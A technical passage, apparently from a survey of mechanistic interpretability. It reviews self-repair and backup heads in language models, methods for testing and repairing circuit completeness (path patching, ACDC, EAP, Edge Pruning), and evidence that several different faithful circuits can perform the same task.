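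#### Single heads in ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran several models on ordinary text, in most cases a million tokens, and knocked out individual heads. They compared a head's *direct effect*, the amount its output adds directly to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit after the knockout. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired the other 0.3.

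Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed almost no repair, and on others the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a process this noisy has a single clear mechanism.

They identified two contributors that are not backup heads. The first is *layer normalisation*, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model converts it into logits. A knockout often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits.

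For example, suppose a token's logit is 3 and the knocked-out head contributed 0.5 of it. Without rescaling, the logit would fall to 2.5. If the divisor shrinks so that the remaining contributions grow by 5%, the logit is 2.5 × 1.05 = 2.625. The drop is then 0.375 instead of 0.5, a quarter smaller, although no component has changed its behaviour.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and over the tokens where each head matters most. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

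The second contributor is a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less after the knockout. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ from prompt to prompt, so a researcher couldn't complete a circuit by adding a short, fixed list of them. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

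#### Dividing the repair between causes

A recent study gives the clearest division for IOI prompts. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, knocked out ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the right name. They added up the changes in every other component's direct contribution to the logit difference. The model repaired 0.97 logits of the loss:

| Source of the repair | Logits | Share |
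| --- | --- | --- |
| Other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 | 53% |
| Weaker suppression by copy-suppression heads | 0.32 | 33% |
| Layer normalisation | about 0.14 | about 14% |

*Copy-suppression heads* lower the logit of a name the model is already about to predict, as negative name mover 10.7 does in GPT-2 small. When the retrieving heads are off, the model predicts the name less strongly, so there is less to suppress. The largest row is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, so it does not isolate the contribution of dedicated backups. They could have contributed more than 0.51 if other components became less helpful.

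The repair also shrinks as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after knockouts that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model repaired about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12. The larger model's copy-suppression heads had only about 0.2 logits of suppression to release, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model.

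Backups still exist in the 12-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment with a larger knockout, freezing the heads that responded most helpfully increased the damage by 0.30 logits. Their effect is easy to overlook because the net change across all the remaining heads was only 0.07. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the helpful response, compared with one in the one-billion-parameter model. A complete circuit for a larger model may therefore need to include many backups that each have a small effect.

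#### Backups as a standing response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that later components respond to the strength of an earlier signal all the time, and that a knockout merely reveals this, whereas a backup is usually pictured as a switch that turns on when another component fails. They tested this on GPT-2 small with pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names trade places. They moved the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from its value on one prompt to its value on the other, and measured how ten later heads responded.

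In seven of the ten heads, the contribution rose roughly in a straight line as the name movers' signal weakened, rather than staying flat and then jumping as a switch would. Five of the seven are backup name movers, and the other two are name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7. The response of 10.7 was seven times as steep as the next steepest.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual on average, but weaker evidence against switching, because an average over 300 pairs could look smooth even if a head switched on at a different point for each pair. Two of the remaining backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response.

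On a separate true-or-false task in four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head often does.

Related behaviour occurs even when nothing has been knocked out. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly reverses the output of the one before it in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. When they removed the earlier layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output instead of against it. The pattern doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the IOI scores, but it could affect completeness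 tests in the five families where it does.

### What self-repair does to the score

Self-repair doesn't necessarily raise the incompleteness score. If the components that compensate belong to the circuit, they run in both the circuit and the full model and can help both. The 26-head circuit includes the two negative name movers, so when K contains only the name movers, weaker suppression by the negative name movers can raise the task scores of both networks. The naïve circuit lacks the negative name movers, so the same effect can contribute to the gap between its score and the full model's.

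Normalisation is different because no one can add it to a circuit as a missing component. It operates in both runs, but the circuit run has many more heads off, so its residual stream may have a different length and be rescaled by a different factor. A tester can check for this by repeating both runs with the normalisation factors fixed at their values from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues fixed them, the IOI backups kept about 80% of the growth in importance that had identified them as backups, so most of that growth is not a side effect of rescaling.

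Rescaling at the final layer is also unlikely to explain the largest IOI score. It multiplies the logit difference by some factor, so it can't make a zero difference nonzero. If the model still had a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit had one of 0.47, a gap of 3.09, the factor would have to be about 7.6.

The four greedy IOI sets may not involve ordinary backups. Each contains at least one previous token head and one induction head, and Rushing and Nanda observe informally that heads of these two types don't seem to be self-repaired. If that holds here, outside heads that work all the time are a more likely cause of the gaps. Freezing the outside heads after removing each set would test this directly.

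### Whether backups belong in a circuit

Suppose the freezing test shows that a gap comes entirely from a backup. Researchers can still disagree about whether the circuit is wrong.

One definition, used in *Bigram Subnetworks*, counts a component as relevant if it matters under *some* ablation. A complete circuit must contain every relevant component, so under this definition it includes backups even if they never affect the intact model.

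The definition is stricter than Wang and colleagues' formula because it also allows knockouts outside the circuit. In the example with the cancelling constants, {A} satisfies the formula. But −1 affects the answer once +1 is off, and +1 affects it once −1 is off, so under the definition both are relevant and {A} is incomplete. *Bigram Subnetworks* says that checking every ablation is often intractable and suggests the weaker criteria of necessity and sufficiency instead. Its own subnetworks, which predict the next token from the current one alone, may not be complete. This is acceptable because they are meant to be one small, understandable starting point to which researchers can add other circuits.

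Others think a circuit should describe what the intact model uses. A model in normal use never loses its name movers. McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against such damage looks like a waste of parameters, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be an uninteresting side effect of putting the model into a state it never normally reaches. On this view, adding every component that could matter after some artificial intervention makes the circuit larger without improving the explanation of ordinary behaviour.

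Both positions are reasonable, and Niels and Iván describe including backups as a debatable design decision. The case for including them is strongest when researchers intend to intervene on the model, because someone who deletes the name movers to stop the model from copying names needs to know that other heads will continue to do it. Leaving them out is easiest to defend when the circuit is meant only to explain how the model answers a fixed set of prompts.

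A head can be a backup on one set of prompts and an ordinary working part on another, which makes the two harder to distinguish. Rushing and Nanda found that the IOI backups also move names in more general text, even with nothing knocked out. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names on the IOI task too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same cue, which the name movers usually remove first.

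Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by stating the two claims separately. For the toy model, they could report {A, B₁} as the circuit in normal operation and list B₂ as a backup that takes over when B₁ is off. The gap of 0.5 for K = {B₁} then refutes only the claim that {A, B₁} also predicts what the model does after a knockout.

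## Finding the missing components and testing again

A damaging subset K proves that a circuit lacks something, but K contains only components that the circuit already has. To repair the circuit, the tester has to find the outside components that cause the gap, add them and search again. Wang and colleagues did one round of this when they added the backup name movers, but left the sets from their greedy search for future work.

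### The repair procedure

The tester starts with a K that still has a high score on fresh prompts, then follows five steps:

1. Shrink K to the heads that the gap depends on.
2. Knock the smaller K out of the full model.
3. Measure which outside components now affect the output.
4. Add those components to the circuit and check that the gap for K closes.
5. Search again on new prompts, with the added components as possible members of K.

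K may include heads that contribute nothing to the gap, because the greedy algorithm adds a head at every step, even when no candidate widens the gap. To shrink K, the tester returns one head at a time to both the circuit and the model, and leaves it there if the gap stays nearly as large. The result can depend on the order in which the heads are returned, but if K is small, the tester can score every subset instead. The four greedy sets for the IOI circuit have 240 subsets in total, which would take four minutes to score at one subset per second.

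To find the outside components, the tester can take the model without K and knock out each outside head in turn. For the IOI circuit, this takes 118 evaluations, or about a minute. If the score falls towards the circuit's, that head was helping to keep the model working. The tester should also add each outside head in turn to the circuit without K.

Removing heads from the model can miss components that adding them to the circuit would find, and vice versa. Suppose that heads x and y, both outside the circuit, can each close the gap alone. Removing one from the model changes nothing, because the other still works, but adding either to the circuit closes the gap. If x and y instead form a chain, adding only one does nothing, but removing either lowers the model's score.

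Adding components to close the gap for one K can open a gap for another, so the tester should keep a list of damaging sets and rescore all of them after each addition. The search also gets harder as the circuit grows. Adding eight heads to a 26-head circuit multiplies the number of subsets by 256, so a lower maximum gap in the next round may partly reflect a less thorough search.

### Path patching

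Knocking out a head reveals its total effect, including any effect through later heads. To find where a head's contribution enters the computation, Wang and colleagues developed *path patching*. It measures how much one head, the sender, affects chosen parts of the model, the receivers, without help from other heads. It uses an ordinary IOI prompt and a substitute prompt with three random names:

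1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the ordinary prompt again, but give the sender its output from the substitute prompt and freeze every other head at its original output. The MLPs and layer normalisation run as usual.
3. Record what the receivers get in this run.
4. Run the ordinary prompt once more, giving the receivers those recorded inputs and letting everything after them run normally. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the path.

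Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them, so the sender can affect the receivers only through the residual stream and the MLPs.

The receiver can be the residual stream just before the logits, which gives the sender's direct effect on the output. It can also be one of a later head's three inputs: the *query* (what the head compares with each position's key), the *key* (what the query is compared with at each position) or the *value* (what the head copies). For example, Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by using the name movers' queries as receivers.

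To find the missing components, the tester keeps K knocked out in every run. Wang and colleagues did this with the name mover heads knocked out and measured direct effects on the logits. That works when knocking out K removes the last stage of the computation, but the four greedy sets all include a previous token head and an induction head, which act earlier. A head outside the circuit that does similar work may contribute nothing useful to the logits directly, so this measurement could miss it.

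The values of the S-inhibition heads are a more promising receiver for these sets, because the signal about the repeated name enters through them. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the output of the induction and duplicate token heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. The keys need a separate test, because duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help through the values but seem to have the opposite effect through the keys.

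### When K mixes several classes

If K contains only the name movers, the tester knows that the missing function is copying a name to the output. But one of the greedy sets spans five classes of heads, and removing it disrupts the detection of the repeated name, the transfer of that signal, and the copying and suppression of names. A head outside the circuit could be compensating for any of these or responding to a combination, so the tester doesn't know which receiver to use.

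Scoring the subsets of K can narrow this down. Suppose that removing the set's induction head and previous token head adds 1.0 to the gap, removing its name mover adds 0.3, and removing all three adds 3.0. The remaining 1.7 comes from removing all three together. The tester should then look for heads outside the circuit whose effect grows only when all three are removed.

### How discovery methods leave components out

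Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method, ACDC, starts with every edge in the model and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the task. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, ACDC discards the edge permanently.

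ACDC therefore *removes* edges from a working run. The opposite strategy starts with a run on the corrupted prompt and *restores* one signal at a time from the working run. Chen and colleagues compare the two strategies on a toy model in which two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed one unit. The table gives the unit's output.

| Heads working | AND | OR | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
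| A₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Removal starts with both heads working. Removing either one lowers the output of the AND and the sum, but the OR still gives 1, so neither head appears to matter there. Restoration starts with neither head working. Restoring either one raises the output of the OR and the sum, but the AND stays at 0.

Which heads of the OR a removal method keeps depends on how it searches. ACDC keeps only the head it tests last. Edge Pruning, which trains a mask to be both faithful and small, also keeps one head, and the mask's starting values determine which. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the others are working, so it finds neither head. When they use restoration instead of removal, all three methods find both heads of the OR but miss heads of the AND in the same way.

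### Combining removal and restoration

Chen and colleagues use both strategies and combine the results. Their version of ACDC discards an edge only if the effects of removing and restoring it add up to less than the threshold. For EAP, they add the gradient estimates from the two runs. For Edge Pruning, they train two masks separately and average them, because training on both objectives together can make the gradients interfere.

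Comparing the two strategies also helps classify the edges. An edge belongs to an AND if only removal finds it, to an OR if only restoration finds it, and to a sum if both find it. This works only if the two strategies produce circuits of about the same size. If the removal circuit is much larger, for example, some edges from sums will be misclassified as parts of an AND.

In the IOI circuit that ACDC found, the inputs to an OR almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while those to an AND usually came from heads with different functions. A missing OR input is therefore likely to have the same function as one of the heads in K, which helps the tester decide where to look.

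The combined method can still miss components when one arrangement feeds into another, as in the earlier example where the output needs component d and at least one of a and x. Removing only a or only x from the working run has no effect because the other remains, and restoring either to the corrupted run has no effect because d is still off. The combined version of ACDC therefore discards whichever of the two it tests first, then keeps the other and d.

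If the result is {a, d}, the repair procedure can find x. With K = {a}, the circuit fails but the full model works. Knocking out x as well makes the full model fail, and adding x to the circuit makes the circuit work again.

#### Tests in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues tested the combined method on IOI, the greater-than task and syntactic agreement. They applied ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to each task and compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

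Completeness was scored by removing the whole circuit from the model. The combined circuits did better than the removal-only circuits, since removing the combined ones raised the KL divergence and lowered accuracy more. The improvement was largest for EAP, as expected for a method that otherwise finds no OR edges. The combined and removal-only circuits were about equally faithful on average, and the restoration-only circuits were less faithful.

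These results support the analysis of AND and OR arrangements, but they provide little evidence about the worst K, because Chen and colleagues did not search over subsets and whole-circuit removal can't detect a substitute that depends on the circuit. Searching greedily for K on both a combined circuit and a removal-only circuit of the same size would test directly whether the method reduces the largest gap.

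Chen and colleagues also measured how much the circuits vary between runs. They extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed, a measure called the *Hamming distance*. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the average distance was lower with the combined method than with removal alone, as the table shows.

| Method | IOI | Greater-than | Syntactic agreement |
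| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 21.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
| EAP | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 89.6 | 97.5 | 108.2 |

Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share no edges would disagree on 2,000, so even the largest reduction is only about 5% of the maximum possible distance. Chen and colleagues report the reductions but not the distances, which makes it hard to judge how much variation remains.

They attribute the reduction to recovering complete OR arrangements, but averaging could explain part of it for Edge Pruning. The average of two noisy masks is usually more stable than either one, whatever the masks contain. Averaging two removal masks from different seeds would be a useful control.

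A method can omit the same components every time, so low variation also isn't evidence of completeness. For example, EAP varied the least of the three methods, but its removal version should miss every OR edge.

### Where additions should stop

A tester could keep adding components until the circuit is the whole model, which passes every completeness test trivially. The in-context learning circuit that Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B shows how quickly a circuit can grow.

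The researchers started with 67 heads. To find more, they knocked out other heads one at a time at the final position of the prompt. They added eight heads from layers 20 to 27 whose removal lowered the score by more than 0.03, and four from earlier layers. When run alone, the resulting 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's score, ranging from 49% to 77% depending on the labels and the replacement values.

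Gao and Gao then screened heads on prompts that used ordinary words such as "animal" and "food" as labels, and added another 110 to the circuit. They had expected at most ten in the last eight layers, but found 37. The final circuit has 189 heads, or 16% of the model's 1,152.

This circuit outscores the intact model, so the distance from the model on the original labels rises from 0.28 to 0.89 on one kind of label and from 0.47 to 1.26 on the other. The 79-head circuit is better if the aim is to match the model. Matching the model more closely would require adding heads that work against the answer as well as heads that support it.

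Testing heads one at a time also did a poor job of showing what was still missing. In layers 0 to 19, 636 of the 640 heads each changed the score by at most 0.02. Yet removing all the early heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 0.38 on one kind of label. Adding the four most important early heads to the circuit reduced this loss only to 0.35. Gao and Gao conclude that the rest comes from hundreds of tiny effects and treat these layers as supplying the circuit's input.

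They tested completeness by removing heads outside the circuit and by checking their groups of heads on fresh prompts. They report no search over subsets K, so the 189-head circuit has a known score only for K = ∅. They did knock out twenty label-reading heads in the full model, which lowered its score by 0.74. Running the 189-head circuit without those twenty heads on the same prompts would give an incompleteness score for that K.

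A sensible rule is to set a threshold in advance and stop when several independent searches find no K that scores above it. The tester should keep an added component only if removing it from the circuit raises the score for some K. If the circuit keeps growing but the largest score stops falling, reporting the remaining gap is more informative than adding more heads.

### Several faithful circuits for one task

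The repair procedure improves one circuit, but a different starting point might lead to a very different result. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied AND and OR arrangements) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to find one circuit, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges.

For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name on every prompt with all other edges set to zero, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Twenty such circuits had only 11 edges in common. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 runs with different random seeds had only 20 edges in common.

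*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that the circuits overlap much more in their heads and MLPs than in their edges, so they often use the same components but connect them differently. The paper's result is therefore a bigger problem for claims about edges than for lists of heads such as the 26-head IOI circuit.

ACDC's circuits also depend on the order in which it tests the heads within each layer. When the team changed only that order, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. An OR arrangement would have this effect, since ACDC keeps whichever input it tests last.

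#### Whether the model uses these circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that several mechanisms are active when the model runs normally. The perfect accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because each circuit runs with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero. A circuit that works under those conditions may behave differently in the intact model.

The smallest circuit in the paper is probably an example. It has three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This path alone gets 86.7% of IOI prompts right. With its query and key inputs off, nothing distinguishes one position from another for the head, so it presumably attends to all of them equally. As a negative name mover, it would lower "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. In the intact model, the same head works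 against the right answer.

Circuits also vary less under a stricter measure, so some of the variety comes from requiring them to reproduce so little of the model's output. When the team trained Edge Pruning circuits for IOI only to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they trained the circuits to match the model's probabilities for all words, the least similar pair shared 34%.

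The paper also gives a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. A large model has an enormous number of possible edge subsets. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the logits, and the subsets sufficiently outnumber the distinguishable outputs, then two subsets with little overlap must produce almost the same output. This shows that the two subsets agree with each other, but their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption.

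#### What this means for a claim of completeness

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes its circuits as complete because removing either one lowers the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. But removing the 1,158-edge circuit leaves 93% of the other circuit's edges in place, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that the removed circuit contained everything that can do the task. Accuracy may be low because the missing 7% is essential to the other circuit, or because the model's other edges interfere.

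Under Wang and colleagues' definition, finding a second faithful circuit is a reason to suspect that the first is incomplete. In the imaginary model with two identical paths, each path is faithful on its own, but a complete circuit must include both.

A second circuit also provides a K to test. Call the two IOI circuits A and B, and let K be the 1,062 edges of A that are not in B. Removing K leaves A with only the 96 edges it shares with B, while the full model still contains all of B. If the model can still do the task but the 96 edges alone can't, A is incomplete. If both fail, B may work only when the rest of the model is off.

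Merging the circuits might fix the problem, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made them useful. The 20 IOI circuits together contain 7,382 edges, about 23% of the model's edges, and the merged circuit would need its own search for a damaging K. Even if it passed, it might not be the only complete circuit. In the toy model with two cancelling constants, both {A} and the whole model are complete. A researcher whose circuit passes every search can therefore claim that it is complete, but needs further evidence to claim that it is the only complete circuit for the task.
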